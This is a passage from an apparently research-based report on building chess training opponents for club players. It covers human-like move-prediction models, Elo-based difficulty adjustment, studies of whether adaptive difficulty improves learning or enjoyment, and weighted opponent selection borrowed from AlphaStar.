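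The latest gains are in predicting the moves of players far above the 1,400 level. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves and adjusts their probabilities using Stockfish's evaluations. For players rated above 3,000, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. Below 2,500, Carlson supplied no engine evaluations and the predictions were as good as Maia-3's, so the result doesn't show whether evaluations would help there. Carlson also found that engines and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied most of the data above 3,000 but almost none in the club range, so a program that imitates 1,400-rated players on Lichess is imitating people.

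### Matching the opponent's strength

Predicting single moves well does not guarantee an even game. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having versions of Allie and the original Maia play 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They grouped the people into 200-point rating bands, calculated each program's performance rating against each band, and measured how far that was from the people's average rating.

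Some versions of Allie used tree search, which seems odd given how much it had harmed Maia's predictions. But Allie's search relies on its own estimates, learned from human games, of which moves people play and who goes on to win. The best version also searched more in positions where people think longer:

1. The network predicts how many seconds a person would spend on the move.
2. The program multiplies this by a constant to get the number of simulated continuations.
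3. It uses the results to choose a move.

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the predicted time for each move by a constant, set so that the program ran 50 simulations per move on average. If the average predicted time were five seconds, the constant would be 10, so an obvious recapture predicted to take one second would get 10 simulations and a 20-second decision would get 200.

| Program | Average gap in rating points | Largest gap | Performance against 1,100-rated players | Performance against 2,500-rated players |
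|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Maia | 146 | 336 | 1,251 | 2,138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1,134 | 2,136 |
| Allie, same search for every move | 80 | 166 | 1,180 | 2,318 |
| Allie, search varying with thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1,196 | 2,528 |

A player rated 49 points above an opponent should average 0.57 per game. With a 146-point gap, the average rises to 0.70, which a trainee would notice. But search mostly helps against strong players. Both programs without search were roughly as strong as their opponents rated below 2,100, and Allie matched 1,100-rated players most closely without it. The 1,400 player can probably do without search too. Maia-3 may match people's strength even better, but Monroe and colleagues' results for it are about prediction, not playing strength.

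Allie also imitates when people resign. In Lichess games it would have resigned in 86 per cent of the positions where the person did, and in 0.1 per cent of the others. Resigning is polite, but a trainee who can't yet convert an extra rook into a win needs to practise that, so a designer might switch resignation off.

In optional comments after each game, one player contrasted Allie with the "absurd mistakes" of the lowest Stockfish level. Several complained that Allie blundered late in the game or paused over forced moves. All the players knew they were playing a program, so their impressions are weak evidence of how human Allie seems.

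### How human the mistakes are

When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time, according to Anderson and colleagues. Their example is a tempting pawn move that Maia predicts players will stop making at a rating of about 1,500. People make these blunders for a reason, unlike an engine that errs at random.

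The other blunders, up to three-quarters of them, are harder to imitate. Many are presumably lapses, and Gaessler and Piezunka suspect that practice against machines leaves players worse at spotting them. A program that always plays the most likely move leaves out lapses, because no single lapse is likely. Choosing moves at random according to their probabilities restores some of them. Maia-3's training also left out moves made under time pressure, when people blunder often.

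Drawing moves at random lowers a program's score on the standard test, which measures how often it matches the human's move. In the knight example, always choosing the likeliest move matches 45 per cent of the players. Drawing moves in proportion matches only 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.25², or about 36 per cent, though it reproduces the group's play exactly. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) makes a similar criticism of move matching. In its models of 16 world champions, adding tree search lowered the share of matched moves but brought the overall distribution of moves closer to each champion's. This may not hold for club players, but a one-point difference in matched moves is a poor reason to choose one program over another.

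A model can also imitate a person's mistake without making it for the same reason. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 features of a position, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal signals. The classifiers were right about 96 per cent of the time at every rating setting. Retraining only the network's last layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest settings from 14 to 83 per cent. So the low-rated version still encodes the threat when it plays the human blunder.

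The trainee faces the same move either way and can punish it, but a coach shouldn't treat the program as a model of why a weak player goes wrong. In 94 per cent of the positions, Jiao and colleagues could identify at least one feature that the high-rated move dealt with and the low-rated move didn't. A post-game review could use these labels to tell the trainee what the opponent had overlooked, which the coach had to work out when the opponent was a weakened engine. The positions were chosen for their clear blunders, so the figure for ordinary games may be lower.

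### Strong programs that allow for a weaker player

A program can also use a model of human play without imitating it. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes strong chess programs built to leave positions a weaker partner can handle. The programs played two team versions of chess. In the first, a coin toss before each move decides which partner plays it. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses a move with it. The weak partner was always a program, usually the version of Maia trained on games by 1,100-rated players.

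They tried three designs:

- The tree program runs a tree search using only Maia's estimates of likely moves and results, so it expects play at Maia's level.
- The expector program simulates the next two moves for every possible outcome of the coin tosses and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves the weak partner might choose.
- The attuned program starts as Leela and trains on 10,000 team games in which Leela and Maia share each side. It learns to value positions by how they turn out when Maia makes some of the moves.

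In an invented example, move A gives a 0.90 chance of winning if the strong partner plays next and 0.30 if the weak one does, while move B gives 0.75 and 0.65. Leela assumes strong play throughout, so it would choose A. The expector averages the two cases, which gives 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B, so it plays B.

| Strong partner | Score against Leela's team, coin-toss game | Score against Leela's team, hand and brain | Score against Leela alone, ordinary chess |
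|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia itself | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The ordinary-chess column uses the attuned version made for the coin-toss game. All three programs are much weaker than Leela, yet their teams beat Leela's team. Weakness alone doesn't explain this, since Maia did badly as the senior partner.

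Much of the expector's gain came from tricking the opposing team. The weak player on that team lost about 1.4 percentage points more winning chance per move after a move by the expector than after one by the expector's weak partner. Leela had no such effect. A version of the expector that only set traps scored 62.5 per cent, against 57 per cent for one that only helped its partner.

This is the more useful finding for a training opponent, which plays against the trainee. The opponent could use a model of 1,400-rated players to find traps they tend to fall into, and avoid setting those traps when the trainee is a beginner. A Maia set to 1,600 could also serve as the comparison player in the regret objective.

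However, the method depends on having the right model. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of similar strength, the expector and attuned programs designed for Maia both scored only 44 per cent. When they used models of 23 individual players and gave the expector the general Maia nearest in rating, its median score was 53.3 per cent, still a win but with only a fifth of the original margin over 50. Maia Chess, the project's own site, describes this work as explaining how to build training bots that play at your level. The experiments had no human players, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

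### What the trainee gains and what it may cost

The 1,400 player will play most tournament games against people near that level. A human-like program lets the player practise spotting their typical mistakes and responding to their usual plans. Newer models can also imitate a specific person. Carlson reports that adapting the original Maia to an individual took at least 5,000 of that person's games, while a more recent method needs about 20. A trainee could therefore practise against an imitation of next month's opponent, or against a copy of their own play to see how easy it is to beat.

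Bad moves may work against a human-like opponent. Suppose a sound move gives the trainee an expected score of 0.50, while a trap gives 0.80 if the opponent falls for it and 0.35 otherwise. If half of 1,400-rated players fall for it, the trap averages 0.575 and the trainee is right to play it. If only a fifth of 1,600-rated players do, it averages 0.44. The trainee will have spent months practicing a trap that stops working as they improve. A full-strength engine would refute the trap at once, so it is useful for the review. Setting the human-like program somewhat above the trainee's rating would also help.

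Another drawback is that Allie and Maia-3 learned from fast games in which each player has only a few minutes, so someone preparing for three-hour club games would be practising against hurried mistakes. Zhang and colleagues warn that their approach is harder to apply to slower games, for which there is less data.

No one has measured how large these benefits and drawbacks are. The University of Toronto announced that Maia was "poised" to be a more effective teaching aid, but the Maia and Allie studies measured prediction and strength, not whether the people playing improved. The closest evidence comes from Riedl and Bogert, who found a link between analysing losses to bots and later playing more accurately against people. Self-selection may explain that link, and the study did not separate human-like bots from other kinds.

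A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign players to train against Maia-3 or a weakened Stockfish, adjust both so that trainees score about half the points, and later have everyone play people they have not met. They should record the results and how often each trainee punishes an opponent's blunder, since human-like practice ought to help most with that.

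## Adjusting difficulty to the trainee

A designer can adjust Allie's strength a few rating points at a time, so they could give the 1,400-rated player a slightly stronger opponent every week. To decide when to change the difficulty and by how much, most adaptive opponents use a loop that measures the trainee's performance, compares it with a target and changes a setting.

Such loops are good at keeping a game at the difficulty the designer chose. It is much less clear that people learn more from them than from opponents that get stronger on a fixed schedule, because few experiments compare the two and most of those found little difference. The evidence that people enjoy evenly matched games more is also weaker than many game designers assume. A loop that adjusts between games is still worth having for the 1,400 player, mainly because it corrects the designer's wrong guesses about how fast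 the player will improve.

### Signal, target and step

The loop has four steps:

1. Measure a signal of how the trainee is doing, such as the result of a game.
2. Compare it with a target, such as half the points.
3. Change a setting, such as the program's rating, in the direction that should close the gap.
4. Play again and repeat.

Teaching programs already adjusted difficulty to the learner in the 1970s. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (Tripathi and Kapralos, 2026) gives the example of a rule that slows the presentation by 20 per cent when a learner's accuracy falls below 70 per cent.

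In chess, the simplest signal for adjusting difficulty is the result. It is hard to misread, but there is only one per game and luck affects it. Signals from inside the game arrive faster. For example, an engine can grade each of the trainee's 40 moves, although simple positions make everyone look accurate.

A signal can also improve while the trainee learns nothing. Tripathi and Kapralos warn that a program rewarded for learners' accuracy may keep presenting similar scenarios, which people pass from memory. A program that gives hints freely can produce high scores from people who fail without them. Measuring results without hints, against an opponent that varies its openings, avoids most of these problems.

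The target can come from any of the objectives discussed earlier, such as an even score. The step size is harder to choose, because a large step makes the program respond to luck and a small one makes it respond late.

### The Elo update

The Elo formula can run the whole loop. Suppose the program's estimate of the trainee is 1,400 and the trainee beats an opponent rated 1,600:

1. The expected score was 0.24.
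2. The actual score was 1, so the result beat the expectation by 0.76.
3. With K at 32, the estimate rises by 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, to 1,424.
4. For an even next game, the program sets its own rating to 1,424.

A draw would have raised the estimate to about 1,408, and a loss would have lowered it to about 1,392. Only the trainee's estimate should change, because the program's strength at a given setting stays the same. In a club game, both players' ratings would change.

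For a target score s other than one half, the opponent's rating should be

estimate + 400 × log₁₀((1 − s) / s)

If the trainee should score 40 per cent, this adds about 70 points, so the next opponent would be rated 1,494.

K is the step size. The table follows from the Elo formula for a program that always sets itself equal to its current estimate, assuming no draws.

| K | Games needed to close half of an error in the estimate | Typical error once the estimate has settled |
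|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 37 points |
| 32 | 15 | 53 points |
| 64 | 7 | 76 points |

The last column is a standard deviation, and it applies even if the trainee's strength never changes. With K at 32, the program will often be 50 points too strong or too weak by chance alone. That isn't a serious problem, because a trainee facing an opponent 53 points too strong should still score 0.42. A K of 32 seems reasonable for someone who plays a few games a week, and 16 would suit someone who plays every evening.

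### Overshoot, slow estimates and deliberate losses

A feedback loop overshoots when it keeps correcting an error it has already fixed. Suppose a program raises its rating by 100 points whenever the trainee has won at least four of the last five games. A trainee whose true strength is 1,600 wins five in a row against a 1,400 opponent, so the program moves to 1,500. The trainee wins again and the program moves to 1,600, which is the right level. The trainee then loses, but four of the last five results are still wins, so the program moves to 1,700.

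A trainee's wins over weaker opponents should not count as evidence of how they will do against the current one. The designer can clear the record after every change in difficulty, or use Elo ratings, which adjust each result for the opponent's rating.

Ratings can also adjust too slowly. With an Elo K-factor of 32, someone who plays three games an evening needs five evenings to halve an error in their rating. New trainees would spend their first week in badly matched games, as would people returning after a long break. A larger K for the first ten games helps. Glickman's Glicko system does something similar automatically. Its uncertainty about a player's rating grows while the player is away, so the next results count for more.

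Some players lose on purpose to get an easier opponent. If the 1,400-rated player deliberately loses ten games against a program that always matches the estimate, each loss lowers the estimate by 16 points, to 1,240 after the tenth. The player should then score about 72 per cent until the estimate rises again. Losses caused by distraction or dropped connections lower the estimate in the same way.

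To discourage a trainee from losing on purpose to get weaker opponents, a designer can limit how far the skill estimate falls in one evening and ignore games that the trainee resigns in the first few moves. It also helps to show the highest level at which the trainee has held an even score instead of a count of wins, since this leaves little to gain from beating a weak opponent.

### Adjusting in the middle of a game

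Video games usually adjust difficulty during play. *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* (Hunicke and Chapman, 2004) describes an early example called Hamlet. The system ran inside the shooter *Half-Life* and tried to detect when a player was about to run out of something essential, such as health.

Hamlet treats the damage the player takes at each moment as a random quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The total over the next t seconds then has mean μt and standard deviation σ√t, and roughly follows a bell curve. With F as before for the share of a standard bell curve below a value, a player with health h runs out with probability

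1 − F((h − μt) / (σ√t))

Suppose a player has 45 points of health and has been losing an average of 2 points a second, with a standard deviation of 4 (these damage figures are invented). The chance of running out within 10 seconds is about 2 per cent, but within 20 seconds it is 39 per cent, so the program might step in. The formula assumes that being hit at one moment doesn't affect the chance of being hit at the next, which is doubtful in a gunfight, where hits tend to come in bursts.

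Hamlet could help a struggling player by leaving a health pack nearby, strengthening the player's ammunition or making enemies less accurate. Hunicke and Chapman distinguish between changing enemies already in the fight and changing those yet to appear. Weakening a current attacker works immediately but can look strange. Players are less likely to notice changes to later enemies, but the effects of those changes are harder to predict. A wrong prediction may require further corrections, which can build up until the game becomes erratic.

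Hunicke and Chapman sketched two policies for adjusting difficulty. "Comfort Zone" would keep players at around half their health, while "Discomfort Zone", for more experienced players, would keep them at 15 to 20 per cent most of the time. Hunicke and Chapman compare the second to a boxing coach, which is close to what a training opponent should be.

However, they planned to fit players with heart-rate monitors and call the work a success if the adjusted game kept them equally aroused and alive for longer. A player can survive longer because the enemies have started missing, without having learned to take cover.

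A recent system for firefighters makes much finer adjustments. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Hard, Too Easy, Just Right*, built a virtual-reality exercise called ProACT, in which trainees put out a spreading fire. The fire takes the opponent's place, and the program aims for the trainee to finish within a chosen period. Every half second, it computes a gap that combines two comparisons: how much fire remains against a planned curve, and how fast the trainee is putting it out against the pace needed to finish on time. A positive gap means the trainee is behind. The program then updates the probability that the fire spreads:

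new probability = old probability − [α × (gap now − previous gap) + β × gap now]

The α term responds to sudden changes, and the β term corrects a persistent lag. With invented settings of α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, if the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability falls by 0.04 + 0.015 = 0.055, for example from 0.40 to 0.345. A language model also chooses, every 20 seconds, which objects in the room should become more or less flammable, but it doesn't control the overall difficulty.

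Wang and colleagues tested the loop on simulated trainees who made a certain share of their moves at random. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs per cell that finished within the target period in a three-dimensional room. "Simple feedback" is a cruder loop that predicts the finishing time from the recent rate of extinguishing.

| Random moves | Fixed, easy | Fixed, hard | Simple feedback | ProACT |
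|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 41 | 22 | 49 |
| 20% | 40 | 35 | 40 | 48 |
| 40% | 65 | 12 | 66 | 61 |
| 60% | 23 | 1 | 23 | 70 |

A fixed setting can do as well as an adaptive one when it suits the trainee, as the easy fire did for trainees who made 40 per cent of their moves at random. ProACT did much better for the least consistent trainees. These figures measure control of difficulty and not learning, because a simulated trainee who moves at random learns nothing.

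A chess program could similarly adjust its difficulty during a game based on its evaluation of the position, as AlphaDDA does, but like outcome-sensitive play, this would soften the consequences of the trainee's blunders. Adjusting between games avoids this problem, so it seems better for the 1,400-rated player.

### Flow theory, and an opponent that only matches

Designers usually justify matching difficulty to skill with the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's flow theory. According to the theory, people reach flow, a state of absorbed, effortful concentration, when a task's challenge balances their skill. Too much challenge frustrates them and too little bores them. Hunicke and Chapman draw this as a channel running upwards, because challenge has to rise with the player's skill, and they built Hamlet to keep players inside it.

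Flow is a theory of experience, and it relates to learning only indirectly, because absorbed people may practise more. Tripathi and Kapralos criticise difficulty adjustment on these grounds, writing that a program can keep learners active and challenged without teaching them anything lasting.

Demediuk, Raffe and Li (2016), in *An Adaptive Training Framework for Increasing Player Proficiency in Games and Simulations*, point out that an opponent that always matches the player changes only when the player does. If the 1,400 player stops improving, the program stays at 1,400 too. The player still scores 50%, so the loop records no error and does nothing to push the player to improve.

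Their remedy adds a slower loop around the fast one:

1. The player meets an adaptive opponent that aims to give them a 50 per cent chance of winning.
2. After each game, the program compares how that opponent behaved with how it behaves against fixed opponents of known difficulty.
3. From this comparison, it estimates the player's level.
4. It follows the level over many games. If progress is slow or stops before the player reaches the desired standard, it changes the target, for example to a 60 per cent chance of winning.

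Their own version was a fighting game whose opponent had five settings, from very defensive to very aggressive. The opponent switched to a more defensive setting when it led by more than 20 per cent of total health and to the most defensive when it led by more than 40 per cent, and became more aggressive when it fell behind. It waited 0.4 seconds between decisions on the most defensive setting and did not wait on the most aggressive.

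Demediuk and colleagues estimated the player's level by recording the share of time the opponent spent in each setting and comparing this profile with its profile against each fixed program. They used cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. In an invented example, the opponent spends 10 per cent of its time on defensive, 50 on balanced and 40 on aggressive. Its shares against the fixed balanced program were 20, 60 and 20, which gives a similarity of 0.93. Against the fixed aggressive program they were 30 per cent balanced, 50 aggressive and 20 very aggressive, which gives 0.88. The player's level is therefore closer to that of the balanced program.

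The pilot study had two players, both members of the research team and new to fighting games, who each played ten games. The estimates placed Player 1 between the balanced and aggressive fixed programs, and Player 2 between the defensive and balanced ones. In matches against these programs, Player 1 beat the balanced one 3–2 and lost to the aggressive one 2–3. Player 2 beat the defensive one 3–2 and lost to the balanced one 1–4. Demediuk and colleagues take these results as confirming the estimates, but 3–2 and 2–3 differ by one game, which could easily be chance. They did not test whether changing the target speeds up learning.

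The framework is easier to apply in chess, because the Elo update estimates the trainee's level even when the games are uneven. The target is also easy to change, but whether to raise or lower it depends on the trainee. The example target of 60 per cent makes the game easier, giving a trainee rated 1,400 an opponent rated about 1,330. A target of 40 per cent gives an opponent rated about 1,470. Someone who has stopped improving because they can win half their games with familiar habits probably needs the stronger opponent, while someone who gets discouraged may need the weaker one.

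The designer must also be sure that progress has stopped. With K at 32, the estimate fluctuates by about 50 points even when skill is unchanged, so one month without a gain is weak evidence of a plateau. The monthly games against a program that never changes are a sounder basis for moving the target, especially when several months of results agree.

### Whether people learn more

The most direct test with game opponents used *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a team shooter played professionally. In *Personalized Adaptive Training Improves Performance at a Professional First-Person Shooter Action Videogame*, Neri, Smeralda and colleagues (2021) trained 21 young adults who played action games but had no experience of competitive shooters. Each trained for 15 sessions of about two hours against computer-controlled enemies, with four computer-controlled teammates in the standard game.

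Neri and colleagues randomly assigned 11 people to the adaptive version, which had 24 levels made from almost 100 custom enemies that differed in reaction time, aim, teamwork, aggression and other skills. Players in this group moved up a level after two consecutive rounds with at least two kills for every death. The other ten played the standard game and chose one of its four difficulty levels before each round. They were told to aim for the same ratio.

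The two groups' kill-to-death ratios did not differ significantly during training. This is unsurprising because the adaptive rule raised the difficulty as soon as a player's ratio became high. Neri and colleagues therefore multiplied each ratio by the difficulty level, so a ratio of 2.3 at level 16 scored 36.8. On this measure, the adaptive group improved faster and finished well ahead.

The scoring favoured the adaptive group. Neri and colleagues multiplied each player's ratio by the difficulty level, and counted the standard game's four levels as 1, 5, 7 and 10 to put them on the same scale as the adaptive levels, which went up to 24. A player on the hardest standard level with a ratio of 2.3 would score 23, and would need a ratio of about 3.7 to reach 36.8. Multiplying also treats level 16 as exactly twice as hard as level 8, which nobody had established. The adaptive players reached harder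 scenarios, but most of those scenarios weren't available to the other group.

Both groups took the same shooting tests before and after training, which allows a fairer comparison. Both improved on most of the tests, and Neri and colleagues found no significant difference between their gains. On two timed courses, the adaptive group cut its time by about 46 seconds on average, against 32 for the other group, but it started slower and was still slower at the end.

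| Course | Adaptive, before | Adaptive, after | Standard, before | Standard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim Course 1 | 2 min 53 s | 2 min 6 s | 2 min 23 s | 1 min 53 s |
| Aim Course 2 | 3 min 22 s | 2 min 37 s | 2 min 48 s | 2 min 15 s |

The groups did not differ on tests of attention, memory and reasoning either. Both got faster at several of these tests, and some gains remained three months later, but without an untrained group it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the games and how much from repeating the tests. With about ten people per group, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for adaptation. Having everyone play the same fixed enemies at the end would have been a much better test.

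In Wang and colleagues' trial of the firefighter exercise, eight people from a university tried all four versions of the fire in random order, in a session of about half an hour. They rated ProACT highest on all eight questions, including whether the difficulty was right for effective learning and whether the exercise helped them develop relevant skills. But the trial did not measure learning, and Soderstrom and Bjork's review suggests that people judge their own learning badly. Wang and colleagues call for tests of transfer.

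Larger randomized trials exist for working-memory training, in which people practise holding and manipulating information for a few seconds. The protocol *Working Memory Training for Children Using the Adaptive, Self-Select, and Stepwise Approaches* describes a comparison in which some children would train at a difficulty adjusted to their results, some would choose their own level, and others would train at a difficulty that rose in steps. It defines near transfer as improvement on tasks built like the training task, and far transfer as improvement beyond the trained ability.

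The resulting paper, *Does working memory training in children need to be adaptive?*, reports that the three groups did about equally well. On one test of recalling letters backwards, nine- and ten-year-olds in the adaptive group averaged 7.1, compared with 5.1 for those who chose their own level. The self-selecting group had only 16 children of that age, and the paper advises caution about the result. No differences remained after six months.

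This is weaker evidence against adaptation than it first appears, because the training groups also did about as well as children who did other activities instead of memory training. If the practice itself transferred little, a better difficulty rule had little benefit to increase. Chess practice does improve chess, so the rule could matter more there.

Trials with adults and clinical groups have mostly compared adaptive training with an easy version:

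- People with mild cognitive impairment trained for five weeks, at either an adaptive or a constant low difficulty. As *The effect of working memory training on patient and informant reported executive function* recounts, the groups did not differ significantly on memory tasks they had not practised.
- Among stroke survivors, in *Limited Transfer of Working Memory Training to Instrumental Activities of Daily Living*, both groups improved equally on an objective memory index, and the adaptive group gained more on one part of a questionnaire.
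- *Cognitive training for children and adolescents with fragile X syndrome* reports an advantage for adaptive training on a visual memory measure close to the training, but only in an analysis done afterwards on the participants with lower mental ages. The advantage did not extend to other measures.

A side review in the meta-analysis *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* is more favourable to adaptive training. Three studies that used it found improvement on a simple test of memory span, while two studies without adaptation found no improvement. But the five studies also differed in other ways, and they are too few to show that adaptation made the difference.

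These trials give little reason to expect a large gain from adapting difficulty. The evidence from educational software is no clearer. Clement and colleagues' tutoring study did not compare test results across its methods of choosing exercises, and Tripathi and Kapralos describe the learning gains from artificial intelligence in education as mixed.

A designer could therefore give the 1,400 player a ladder that starts at 1,400 and rises by 25 points every fortnight. After three months the opponent would be rated 1,550. If the trainee had reached only 1,450, they would score about 36 per cent and fall further behind at each step. The Elo loop would respond to the trainee's results by raising the difficulty more slowly. That protection is easy to program, and it is a better argument for adaptation than any of the learning results.

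### Whether people enjoy it more

*Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* (Cutting, Deterding and colleagues, 2023) reports the *Explorers vs Owls* study, which tested flow theory's central claim. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, so they could not choose a favourable measure after seeing the data.

The game takes a few minutes and resembles a simple board game. Each side has three pieces on a grid of hexagonal tiles that hold one to three coins. A piece moves in a straight line and collects the coins where it lands, and the tile it left turns to lava. The side with more coins at the end wins. The computer opponent aimed to finish with the player 15 coins ahead, level, or 15 behind. Cutting and colleagues assigned 311 people recruited online to these three versions in rotation. Everyone played a tutorial and two full games, answered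 questions about enjoyment, and then, having earned their payment, chose whether to play again.

| | Easy | Balanced | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 100 | 109 | 102 |
| Median margin in the last game, in coins | +18 | −1 | −15 |
| Players who won | 100% | 13% | 6% |
| Average enjoyment, out of 49 | 39.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| Chose to play again | 20% | 29% | 30% |

The opponent came close to its targets, but neither enjoyment nor the choice to play again differed significantly between the versions. People who won every time reported enjoying the game about as much as people who lost nearly every time.

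The title is a little stronger than the data support. With about 100 people in each group, a gap of 10 percentage points in replaying could be chance, but it is also compatible with a true gap of 20. Cutting and colleagues read an exploratory link between winning and replaying as a hint that easier games keep people playing longer, but that doesn't fit their table well, since the group in which everyone won replayed least.

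Two short games with a new toy are also very different from three months of chess. Novelty may have kept enjoyment high in every group, and the participants were paid. The opponent adjusted to keep the same margin however much people improved, so nobody could enjoy the sense of getting better. Cutting and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing different rates of improvement. The rate of improvement may matter a great deal for training, where visible progress could be a large part of why people come back.

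Earlier research was no more consistent. Cutting and colleagues found only five studies that related an objective measure of balance to a separate measure of enjoyment or engagement:

- In online chess, enjoyment peaked when the two sides' pieces were about equal in value.
- A follow-up with digital games found the same pattern, but an experimenter stopped play by hand at chosen scores, which could have introduced bias.
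- In a large online maths game, people played longer the easier it was.
- A follow-up to the maths study found a peak at moderate difficulty, but only when players chose the difficulty themselves.
- Children learning to read were equally engaged at success rates of 60 and 80 per cent.

So the 1,400 player may not need an even score to enjoy the games, and the designer has some freedom to choose the target for its effect on learning. That freedom probably has limits, since none of these studies followed people through months of losing. Letting trainees choose between a few levels is a low-risk precaution, given the maths result and the lack of harm in the children's memory trial.

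A program is also at a disadvantage when players know it is a computer, and no difficulty setting can remove this. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which people played competitive games against an opponent they either believed was a person or knew was a computer. Pooling 25 results from nine of the studies, Ito found that responses were 0.63 standard deviations higher against opponents believed to be human (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.94). With a difference of that size, the average person in the human-opponent group would score higher than about 74 per cent of those in the computer-opponent group.

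The pooled figure combines different outcomes and study designs. The advantage was 0.44 for motivation, which matters most for continued practice. It was above 1 for excitement and pleasant emotion, but those estimates came from only two and three studies, respectively. The largest effects came from two experiments led by Ravaja in which people actually played against a person or a computer, so some of the difference may reflect how the opponents played. In the studies that disguised the opponent, the effects on motivation ranged from about zero to 0.61.

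Ito did not examine the opponent's strength, so the finding doesn't show whether a better-matched program would narrow the gap. But it suggests that playing human-like moves won't by itself make a program such as Allie as motivating as a club opponent. Deceiving trainees about who they are playing would be a poor solution. It makes more sense for the 1,400 player to keep a weekly club game and use the program for the rest of the schedule.

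## Choosing which opponents to practise against, and in what order

Suppose the 1,400 player has time for twenty games a month against programs, on top of the weekly club game. A designer could assign all twenty to one program whose strength follows the player's rating, or spread them over several programs that differ in strength and style. The evidence favours spreading them, with most games against opponents near the player's own level. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from programs that learn, not from people. Only one experiment in this section measured how an opponent's way of playing changed people, and its task was moving a pen across a tablet.

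### Perfect, erring and self-chosen opponents

Epstein's *Toward an Ideal Trainer* (1994) is an early study of how the choice of practice opponent affects learning. The learner was Hoyle, a program that Rattermann and Epstein later compared with students. Hoyle learned three small board games by playing against a perfect opponent, opponents that sometimes moved at random, or itself. After training, Epstein had it play four challengers of different strengths. She measured its reliability, or how dependably it avoided losing, and its power, or how well it won when a challenger gave it the chance.

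Practice against a perfect opponent prepared Hoyle poorly for weaker ones. In lose tic-tac-toe, where three in a row loses, Hoyle trained until it had drawn ten games in a row against perfect play. It then lost 12 per cent of its test games to an expert that made occasional mistakes. A perfect player steers every game into the same few good lines of play, so Hoyle had learned those. The expert's mistakes led to positions Hoyle had never seen, some of them dangerous.

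Ten straight draws are also weaker evidence of skill than they seem. A player who loses 12 per cent of games to an opponent still has a 28 per cent chance of playing ten games without a loss (0.88¹⁰). In the terms used earlier, the draws measured performance, and the games against the expert tested transfer.

Epstein found that random mistakes by the opponent are an unreliable way to broaden a learner's practice, although they do take the learner off the usual lines. Suppose the opponent has five legal moves each turn, one of them best, and the learner needs to meet a position that arises only after two particular mistakes on two particular turns. Random mistakes may seldom produce that position.

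| Share of the opponent's moves that are random | Chance that four moves running are all the best | Average number of games before the needed position arises |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Never |
| 10% | 72% | 2,500 |
| 25% | 41% | 400 |
| 50% | 13% | 100 |

No rate of random moves lets the learner both reach the position often and get enough practice there against competent play. With few random moves it almost never reaches the position, and with many it gets there but seldom faces four good moves in a row.

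A program that trains by self-play can miss important situations, because it only reaches positions that its own play leads to.

Epstein combined the methods. In "lesson and practice" training, Hoyle repeated a cycle of two games against the perfect player followed by seven self-directed practice games. The lessons supplied examples of good play, and Hoyle explored variations around them in practice. Epstein found this blend particularly effective and concluded more broadly that a learner needs varied experience against opponents of many levels.

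Human coaching often works in much the same way, with a lesson from a stronger player followed by practice alone. That is a weak reason to try it with the 1,400-rated player. Hoyle's games were small enough for a program to play perfectly, which no program can do in chess.

### Playing past versions, and AlphaStar's weights

Later learning programs mostly practise against copies of themselves. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that programs trained this way can forget how to beat earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock will lose to a new version that plays paper, which will lose to one that plays scissors. Training eventually returns to rock, so the program hasn't improved even though each version beat the last.

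Fictitious self-play avoids the cycle by drawing opponents equally from all past versions of the agent. But *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that this wastes many games on versions now too weak to teach anything.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, weighted the draw instead. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call this prioritized fictitious self-play. Let x be the learner's chance of beating a given opponent. The chance of drawing that opponent is

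f(x) / (sum of f(x) over all the opponents in the pool)

They used two versions of f:

- f(x) = (1 − x)^p favours the opponents that beat the learner most often. A larger p makes the preference stronger, and an opponent the learner always beats gets no games.
- f(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents of about the learner's own strength.

Both are easy to work out for the 1,400 player. The four opponents below come from the earlier table of Elo ratings, with the player's expected score in place of x.

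| Opponent's rating | x | Share of games, (1 − x) | Share of games, (1 − x)² | Share of games, x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.09 | 39% | 49% | 13% |
| 1,600 | 0.24 | 33% | 34% | 28% |
| 1,400 | 0.50 | 22% | 15% | 39% |
| 1,100 | 0.85 | 6% | 1% | 20% |
| Expected points from 20 games | | 5.5 | 4.3 | 8.9 |

For the 1,600 opponent in the last column, the weight is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.18. The four weights add up to 0.64, so this opponent's share of the total is 0.18/0.64, or 28 per cent.

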